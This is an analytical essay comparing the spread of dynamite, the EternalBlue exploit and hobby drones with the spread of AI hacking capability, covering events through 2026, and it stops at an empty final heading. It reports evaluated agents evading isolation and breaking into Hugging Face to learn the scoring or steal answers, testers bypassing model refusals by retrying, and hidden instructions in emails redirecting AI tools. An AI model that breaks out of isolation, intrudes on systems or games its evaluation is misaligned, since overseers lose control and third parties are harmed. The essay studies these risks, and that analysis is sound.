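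The evidence only partly supports Cronin's claim that dynamite set off the first global wave of modern terrorism. Anarchists carried out several of their most famous killings without explosives. One stabbed the French president in 1894, and another shot the king of Italy in 1900. Gunpowder could also kill many people. In 1867, Fenians trying to blow a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London used too much of it and killed 12 people.

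Access to explosives also explains little about where the attacks happened. Buenos Aires had 10,000 or more anarchists, probably the largest such community in the world, yet it had no terrorist attacks before 1905, when dynamite had been on the market for almost 40 years. Jensen attributes the later attacks there to a harsh crackdown on immigrants and trade unions. Around 1907 the French police counted nearly 1,500 Russian "terrorists" in Paris, but these exiles rarely attacked French targets. Dynamite greatly increased the number of people who could carry out a bombing, but how many of them tried depended mostly on politics.

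### Controls on explosives

Britain began regulating the making and sale of dynamite in 1875, before the Fenian campaign. Colonel Vivian Majendie, the government's Inspector of Explosives, advised on the law and later investigated the bombs, and his work began bomb forensics in Britain. In February 1884 a clerk at Charing Cross station found a bag containing slabs of dynamite, a clock and a pistol mechanism that had misfired. Majendie concluded from the American clock that the plot had come from across the Atlantic, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*.

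Parliament had passed a much harsher law the year before. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary told the House of Commons on 5 April 1883 that police had arrested a man in London with about 90 kilograms of liquid, apparently nitroglycerine, in rubber bags. Four days later both Houses passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day. It set maximum sentences of life imprisonment for causing a dangerous explosion, 20 years for attempting one and 14 years for possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances. The Spectator's *News of the Week* noted that the Act placed the burden of proof on the accused.

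The House of Lords debate, also in Hansard, was mainly about a difficulty that recurs with every widely useful technology. Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition there, complained that the government was legislating in a panic. The bill's definition of an explosive substance covered ingredients such as sulphuric acid, sawdust and cotton waste, which many innocent people owned. The Lord Chancellor replied that a law that ignored the ingredients would be useless, because a bomber could combine them at any moment. To protect innocent owners, the Act made guilt depend on a suspected unlawful purpose and required the Attorney General's consent to each prosecution. Salisbury also wanted the law to be temporary, but it is still in force. The Lord Chancellor had answered that the danger was permanent, since the substances and the knowledge of how to use them would remain even if this conspiracy ended.

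Policing became international more slowly. Until about 1900, European anarchists who emigrated usually escaped surveillance. The police chief of Paterson, New Jersey, said that no anarchists lived there, although the city had hundreds if not thousands, including the man who later killed the king of Italy. After that assassination, Italy, Germany and Austria began to station police and spies abroad. In the United States, dynamite terrorism helped lead to wider FBI surveillance, according to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Bombers were still hard to find, and the people behind most of the 80 explosions in Barcelona remain unknown.

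Dynamite is an exception to the three-stage path because the technology moved from civilians to states. It started in private companies, and the first danger was industrial accidents, followed by misuse by individuals. Armies found dynamite too unstable for artillery shells, but they adopted Nobel's later explosives and his method of detonation.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue follows the path from states to individuals much more closely. It is an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, built it around a flaw in the way Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. An attacker could use it to run programs on a distant computer without a password or any mistake by the user. The NSA knew of the flaw for several years and did not tell Microsoft, because it wanted to keep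 using the exploit. The decision resulted from rivalry between states. Reporting the flaw would have protected American computers, but the agency would have lost a way into foreign ones.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in 2016. Nobody has publicly established who its members were. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April.

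WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it encrypted each machine's files and demanded 300 to 600 dollars to unlock them. In a few days it infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Estimated losses run as high as four billion dollars. The spread slowed sharply after a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked for before continuing. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

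NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like another attempt at extortion, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, then spread using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost 300 million dollars. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage in the billions of dollars, with ten billion a commonly cited figure.

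By early May, before WannaCry appeared, unidentified criminals were also using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. This did far less damage than WannaCry, and many victims probably noticed only that their machines had slowed down.

The leak let anyone download EternalBlue, but if the governments were right, states carried out the two most harmful attacks. Both states could probably attack foreign computers already, and EternalBlue gave them a faster way to do it without the expense of finding the flaw. NotPetya, which the White House called "reckless and indiscriminate", also shows how hard it is to separate misuse from accident. Its makers clearly meant to do damage in Ukraine, but it is much less certain that they meant to close ports around the world.

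### Armed hobby drones

Small drones reached individuals through ordinary shops. In 2011 American prosecutors charged a Massachusetts man with planning to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane full of explosives. Islamic State later fitted grenades and small bombs to hobby drones in Iraq and Syria. Students at the University of Virginia spent less than 2,500 dollars building a 3D-printed drone that navigated with an Android phone. Since 2022 both armies in Ukraine have used modified commercial drones in large numbers, so the technology has also moved from civilians to armed forces, as dynamite did.

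A person who can operate one drone cannot necessarily field a coordinated swarm. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, expects the software for autonomous weapons to spread easily by copying, but thinks building the hardware for swarms may take the resources of a larger actor. He doubts that anyone can prevent simple, small-scale uses.

### Two theories of spread

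Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment" is meant to predict which technologies violent individuals and small groups will take up. Cronin says these technologies tend to be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many purposes, and are usually not the most advanced of their kind. Dynamite fits this description well. Nobel invented a better explosive, blasting gelatine, in 1875, but customers were slow to accept it.

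Her other main case, the Kalashnikov rifle, began as a state secret. The Soviet army adopted it in the late 1940s, and the Soviet Union did not supply it even to its North Korean allies during the Korean War. After 1956 Soviet leaders used the rifle to win friends and earn money, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and elsewhere were soon making it. It then reached insurgents and terrorists worldwide. The rifle did pass from a state to private hands, but largely because governments chose to share it, and there was no distinct period in which accidents were the main danger.

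Deborah Avant, a reviewer in Law and colleagues' roundtable, objected that almost all of Cronin's criteria also describe technologies that are good for society. A smartphone, for example, is cheap, portable and useful for many things. The criteria are therefore better for predicting which technologies will spread than which will do harm. Avant also asked why Cronin had picked dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin answered that they had affected political violence far more than their rivals, and that her book also examines why other explosives and firearms failed to catch on. Comparing successes with failures is better than studying successes alone, but two technologies chosen for their large effects cannot show how often the theory would give a false alarm.

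In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a major innovation, a military organisation needs enough money to buy or build it and the ability to reorganise itself around it. An aircraft carrier requires a lot of both, since a navy must pay for the ship and then change how it trains, promotes and fights. States that cannot meet these requirements look for a substitute, such as an alliance.

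Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates, so money can't explain which groups adopted it. Horowitz expects older groups to be slower to adopt it because they are set in their ways, and he uses a group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. His theory depends on flexibility, so it is hard to test without agreement on how to measure it.

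The theories are compatible, since the weapons Cronin expects to spread to individuals are those for which both of Horowitz's requirements have fallen so low that one person can meet them. Horowitz's theory also helps explain why rich but badly run nuclear projects failed, which Cronin's list of product features would not. Neither theory, as stated, explains EternalBlue very well, because it was much harder to invent than to acquire. The NSA needed skilled specialists to find the flaw and write reliable code, while everyone else needed only an internet connection and enough skill to adapt the result. By contrast, someone who steals a nuclear bomb design still has to obtain fissile material.

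### Comparing the bottlenecks

The table compares the five technologies. The last column gives the worst known result of one attack, whether the attacker was a state, a group or a single person.

| Technology | Bottleneck | Ease of copying | Detectability | Greatest harm per user so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Hard, since each bomb needs more material | High, because production plants are large | Roughly 70,000 to 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima |
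| Pathogens as weapons | Practical skill and, for a pandemic, knowing which germ to use | Easy for someone with the skill, since germs multiply | Low, because medical research uses similar equipment | For private attackers, five deaths (anthrax letters, 2001); potentially a pandemic |
| Dynamite | Very little once it was on sale | Fairly easy, but each bomb needs more ingredients | Low before an attack; the remains hold clues | Tens of deaths |
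| Software exploits | Finding an unknown flaw | Almost free | Low before use; defenders can then study the code | Billions of dollars (NotPetya) |
| Hobby drones | Very little for one; money and coordination for a swarm | Software is free to copy, but each drone costs money | Low at purchase; some models report their location to the maker | Usually a few deaths per flight |

Dynamite and drones spread to individuals because ordinary customers wanted them, so bombers needed nothing scarcer than what miners and hobbyists already bought. Exploits had no such market, but a single leak was enough to spread them. Being easy to copy does not guarantee that a technology will spread, however. Germs copy themselves, yet biological attacks by individuals have been rare and mostly small, probably because the necessary tacit knowledge is still hard to acquire. A technology can also spread even if it is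 easy to detect in use. Anyone can see a drone in flight, but by then it may be too late to stop it, and its purchase looks like millions of others.

### Do weapons that reach individuals do less damage?

So far, individuals have obtained weapons that kill relatively few people per use, such as dynamite, rifles and small drones, while nuclear weapons have stayed with states. Part of the reason is that the damage from a conventional explosive depends on how much of it there is, and one person can buy and move only a limited amount. The truck bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995 contained over two tonnes of explosive, mostly fertiliser, and killed 168 people, about one four-hundredth of the lowest estimate of deaths at Hiroshima.

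The pattern also reflects governments' choices. The Soviet Union shared its Kalashnikov rifle widely but never gave any ally its own nuclear warheads. Governments guard the most destructive weapons most closely, so the weapons that reach individuals tend to be weaker. This is reassuring only while making the dangerous weapons requires something that governments can restrict. If nuclear weapons had been as easy to make as in Bostrom's thought experiment, there might be no long peaceful record from which to draw the pattern.

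A weapon that does little damage per use can still do a lot of damage overall. In her reply to the reviewers, Cronin cites an estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year, more than most estimates of the deaths from the two atomic bombings combined. The figure comes from a journalist and is very rough, and many of those who fire the rifles are soldiers or militiamen, not people acting alone. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Kalashnikovs would have killed far more people since 1945 than nuclear weapons have.

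Software breaks the pattern in one way, because its damage does not depend on how much material the attacker has. A worm can reach hundreds of thousands of computers because each infected machine copies it to others. For decades, individuals have been able to use software to disrupt more businesses at once than a bomber with dynamite could. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that 15-year-olds were once able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

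However, the harm from software exploits has mostly been financial, and exploits can be patched. In 1883 the Lord Chancellor argued that Parliament needed a permanent law until science found a way to make explosives harmless. A patch does almost exactly that to an exploit and is as easy to copy, but getting people to install it is difficult. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched computers.

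A major attack also requires more than an exploit. The makers of NotPetya had to break into an accounting company, write the destructive program and combine several ways of spreading it. In 2017 such work still favoured organised teams, which may be why an exploit available to everyone did the most damage when states used it. AI agents that can do this work for a single user would reduce that advantage.

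## How fast do AI capabilities spread?

AI capabilities spread in two ways. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so over the years more actors can afford to do it themselves. Actors can also use a model someone else has trained by paying for access, downloading it or stealing it, and downloads can spread a capability in a day.

### The access effect and the performance effect

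*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a function to describe how cheaper training spreads capabilities. A developer who spends i dollars on the computing for a training run gets a model with performance p = f(i). Performance here means a direct measurement, such as the share of photographs a model labels correctly. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and the training method determines how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time, so f rises.

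The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance because that level costs less. The performance effect advances the frontier, the best performance available at a given time, because the biggest spenders get more performance for the same money.

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Two trends that Pilz and colleagues cite nearly account for this drop. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period. Better methods halved the computing needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold, and the actual fall was at least 200-fold.

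These figures are out of date and concern a small model. For current general-purpose models, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three actors, which are a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. At first none of them can afford to train a model with "Capability X". As f rises, the large investor can afford it first, then the secondary actor, then the individual. The table adds invented budgets of $100 million, $3 million and $2,500, and an assumed sixfold fall in cost each year.

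| Year | Cost of training for Capability X | Who can afford it | Large investor's budget as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | Nobody | 0.17 |
| 1 | $100 million | Large investor | 1 |
| 3 | $2.8 million | Large investor and secondary actor | 36 |
| 7 | $2,100 | All three | About 47,000 |

The individual gets Capability X six years after the large investor. In general, the delay in years between two actors is ln(R) / ln(6), where R is the ratio of their budgets. By year 7, Capability X has reached everyone, but the large investor can train something far more capable for the same $100 million, so the richest actor still has the most advanced capabilities.

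The real lead is probably larger than in this example. Leading companies have raised their spending as well as their efficiency. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. These companies have also stopped sharing their methods. OpenAI published how it designed and trained GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so f may rise more slowly for outsiders. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep learning to do more valuable tasks.

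However, a lead at the frontier does not stop others from reaching a fixed level of capability. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for better models to improve on them. If a harmful act likewise needs only a certain level of ability, an attacker who reaches that level can carry it out, however far ahead the best model is. The lead then helps only if defenders can use it to block the attack.

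### Paid access, published weights, theft and copying

Most people who use AI do so through paid access or a free product, where the company runs the model on its own computers and users send it requests. This can spread a capability to millions of people very quickly, but the company keeps control because it can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban users or withdraw the model.

A company gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can then run and modify the model without paying for the original training. If the large investor in the example published its model in year 1, the individual would have Capability X six years earlier.

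*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. People can download the model, share it and run it on private machines where no one can monitor it. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI rarely needed to undo it in its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

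The leaked hacking tool EternalBlue was also impossible to recall, but Microsoft could patch the flaw it used. A general-purpose model does not depend on any one flaw, so no single patch would make every copy harmless. Better defences can still reduce the damage a given model can do. Published weights also have benefits, including for safety. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can study a model's internal workings without the company's permission.

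When a model is stolen, one actor gets the file that publication would give to everyone. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret. The theft would then intensify rivalry between states without making the model more available to individuals. If the thief put the file online, as the Shadow Brokers did with the American exploits, the result would be the same as publication.

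A developer can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many requests and training another model on the answers. The copy is an approximation, and the developer still has to pay for training, though reaching a given performance may cost less. The original company can block suspicious accounts but can't take back answers it has sent. Distillation may also pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did poorly on hacking tests. One plausible reason is that a model that refuses hacking requests provides few examples to train on.

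### From closed models to open weights

Capabilities usually appear in open-weight models a few months after they appear in closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

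The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The general lag therefore depends partly on whether a few Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, and they could stop at any time.

Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI averages the lag over several months, using its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity.

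| Measurement | Ability | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These measurements show no steady trend. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capabilities at three months in October 2025, and it had grown slightly by the following May. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank; it had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In Raschka's data, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

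A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones.

### From the frontier to a home computer

The leading open-weight models are too large for most home computers. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, takes up about 500 gigabytes. The RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Individuals therefore have to rent larger machines or wait for someone to make a smaller model with the same ability.

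In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, and the best models have improved a lot since.

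A more recent forecast implies a longer delay. At the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a card of this kind would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released in November 2025 and February 2026. If Osman is right, that level of hacking ability would reach home computers roughly two years after it appeared at the frontier. Osman called the forecast conservative, so the delay could be shorter.

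Renting computers to run AI models is already cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. But a company that rents out computers can keep records and cut off a customer, while a person running a model at home needs nobody's cooperation. The time a capability takes to reach home computers is therefore the better guide to when nobody can stop a determined individual from using it.

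### Benchmarks and dangerous ability

Public benchmarks can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than to one whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Open-weight models also did clearly worse on practical work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

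The lag also varies by ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Even within hacking, one model's lag can differ greatly between tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier on AISI's short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

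A long attack is closer to what a real attacker would have to do, so the larger lag may be more relevant. AISI regards the evidence from long attacks as weaker, though, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that completed an attack there might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they cannot show how quickly the ability to help someone make a biological weapon spreads.

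When closed models have safeguards, the benchmark lag between closed and open-weight models can make an open-weight release look less important than it is. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model released four months later are equally good at writing exploits, but the closed model reliably refuses to write them for criminals. Criminals gain the ability only when the open-weight model is released. For them, the release is a jump from whatever they could do before, and it matters little that the model is behind the frontier.

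Defenders may also have more time than one would infer from the public record. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used such a model to find and fix flaws, defenders could start preparing before the lag in his data begins. But companies do not always learn promptly what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues point out that particular capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance improves continuously, and that some dangerous ones may be discovered only after wide release.

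An average lag therefore can't show when a particular harmful act becomes possible for a particular group. To find that date, testers would have to define the act, find the level of ability it requires, and check when a model without effective safeguards first reaches that level.

### Companies first, then the public

The most advanced AI hacking abilities of 2026 appeared first at a company, Anthropic. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. About five months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that its abilities were similarly strong and that attackers could easily bypass its safeguards.

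Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an independent measurement broadly supports their findings on ability. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 and Mythos Preview scored 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171. The period in which only companies had roughly this level of ability thus lasted less than half a year, though companies still had the most capable models.

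Nuclear weapons, by contrast, began with a government and have spread only to other governments. Governments have partly been customers for AI. In July 2025, for example, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments also test companies' models, as AISI does, and some develop their own. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published all of it.

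Technology developed by companies can still create structural risk, because companies can race each other as states can. A government that depends on private suppliers may also want its country's companies to stay ahead, which would add rivalry between states to commercial competition. AI could therefore become more of a concern for states as it spreads, reversing the order in the three-stage claim.

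When a model's weights are published, the later stages of that claim also happen at the same time. North Korea needed decades to become a nuclear power, but it could download GLM-5.3 on the same day as a university laboratory or a student. They would differ in how many copies they could run and how well they could use them, but there would be no period in which only laboratories had the model. Accidents by careless users and attacks by malicious ones would both become possible on the day of release.

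## What risks appeared as AI hacking ability spread in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents under test at a leading developer broke into another company's systems. By October, both criminals and a group linked to the Chinese government were using AI agents to attack networks. AI hacking ability spread so quickly that events from April to December can show whether the risks followed the three-stage order of state rivalry, then accidents, then misuse.

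### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. These organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

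In response, some software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by the autumn, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran on the model. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time, and no model had completed any of them before April 2025. The other test, The Last Ones, was the same 32-step network attack that AISI later gave to open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

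The result may understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. But the network was small and weakly defended, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the industrial equipment.

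Restricting Mythos Preview kept attackers from using that model but could not stop other companies from developing the same ability. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that by 1 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, though ten attempts each are too few to show that it was better than the first version. The unofficial site mythos.one dates the public release of a related model, Fable 5, to 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. Fable 5's safeguards passed high-risk requests to a different model.

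### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluator METR in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

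Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it counts as an accident, specifically a case of misalignment. Better isolation would probably have prevented it. California similarly alleged, when it sued OpenAI in November, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, as it did at Uber, but showing that would take evidence about how OpenAI made its decisions.

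Other developers had accidents too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

These accidents happened among the few companies with the most capable models, before comparable ability had spread widely. Castle Bravo happened at roughly the same stage in the spread of the hydrogen bomb, and the reason may be similar. A developer has to test a new model's hacking ability to find out how dangerous it is, and the test itself can cause an accident. Accident risk could therefore be high even when only one company has such a capable model.

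### Artex

The autumn attacks relied heavily on Artex, a free program that lets almost any AI model carry out a cyberattack. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and a team of AI agents pursues it with little further help, from exploring the target to copying its data. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer released Artex in July or August, saying it was meant for organisations to test their own defences. The FBI reported on 13 November that both criminals and states were using it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

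Artex works with leading closed models, including Claude and GPT, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' machines that the FBI examined. DeepSeek's Flash family was especially common. It was cheap and capable enough, and it lacked effective safeguards. The attackers did not need a model like Mythos Preview, but they had previously lacked a convenient way to make a cheaper one do the work.

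The engineer withdrew Artex on 8 October and denied responsibility for the crimes, but other people had already copied and modified it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 per cent first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers rather than attackers, but the count suggests that withdrawing Artex did little to stop its spread.

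Criminals misused Artex to attack South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Amazon also found that groups with links to China stole login details for AI services and used that access to search for more, leaving the victims to pay for the computing. A company that keeps its model's weights private can still lose control of access this way, but it can cancel a stolen account once it notices the theft.

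The main example of state use is an attack on ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that the group had been active since 2021 and had broken into government, defence, energy and other organisations since September. In October it used stolen login details from ConnectWise's backup service to try to enter the accounts of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

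Most of the group's attempts failed, but in several cases it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft identified Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses from the ConnectWise attack with those in its own investigations. This match is better evidence of which group carried out the attack than of who ordered it. Earlier in October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had denied knowing about the Artex attacks then in the news.

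The ConnectWise attack was deliberate, so it also counts as misuse. But if Storm-0940 was working for the Chinese government, its motive was probably rivalry between states. Stopping the group would have prevented this attack, but other governments would still have had the same reasons to spy, so the pattern of such attacks is a structural risk.

### How much did attacks increase?

During the autumn, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went from warning of a rise in attacks to reporting one. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the agency's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, though officials saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September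 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These statements may not contradict each other. Victims often discover and report an attack weeks after it happens. The earlier statements also compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the report of 24 November concerned AI-assisted attacks on weaknesses that the NCSC said were not new. The NCSC also said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI agents made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, but they tended to be noisy and easy to detect.

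The FBI put more emphasis on who could now attack, warning that Artex let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Both agencies can be right, because an experienced criminal could already do what Artex does, only more slowly, while a beginner could not. Of the four factors that Murray and colleagues multiplied, Artex increases the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, but not necessarily the damage per success. This wider access also meets the test for diffusion set out at the start.

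Figures from Japan suggest how large the increase may have been. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not count these separately, and a single attack on a supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. News of the attacks may also have prompted companies to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed.

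On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The term "super intelligence" is misleading, because the FBI applies it to tools like Artex, which mostly ran on cheap models. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, and the FBI did not say how many incidents there were, as ThreatRoundup notes.

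The biggest known theft of the autumn relied much less on AI. In late October hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

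If Segal is right, AI was part of the victim's weakness, not the source of the attackers' skill. The theft was misuse by a state, but it is poor evidence that the spread of AI hacking ability made North Korea more dangerous. The FBI's December warning also covers this kind of weakness. An AI tool that reads emails or invoices from outside a company may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

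### Kimi K3.1 Pro

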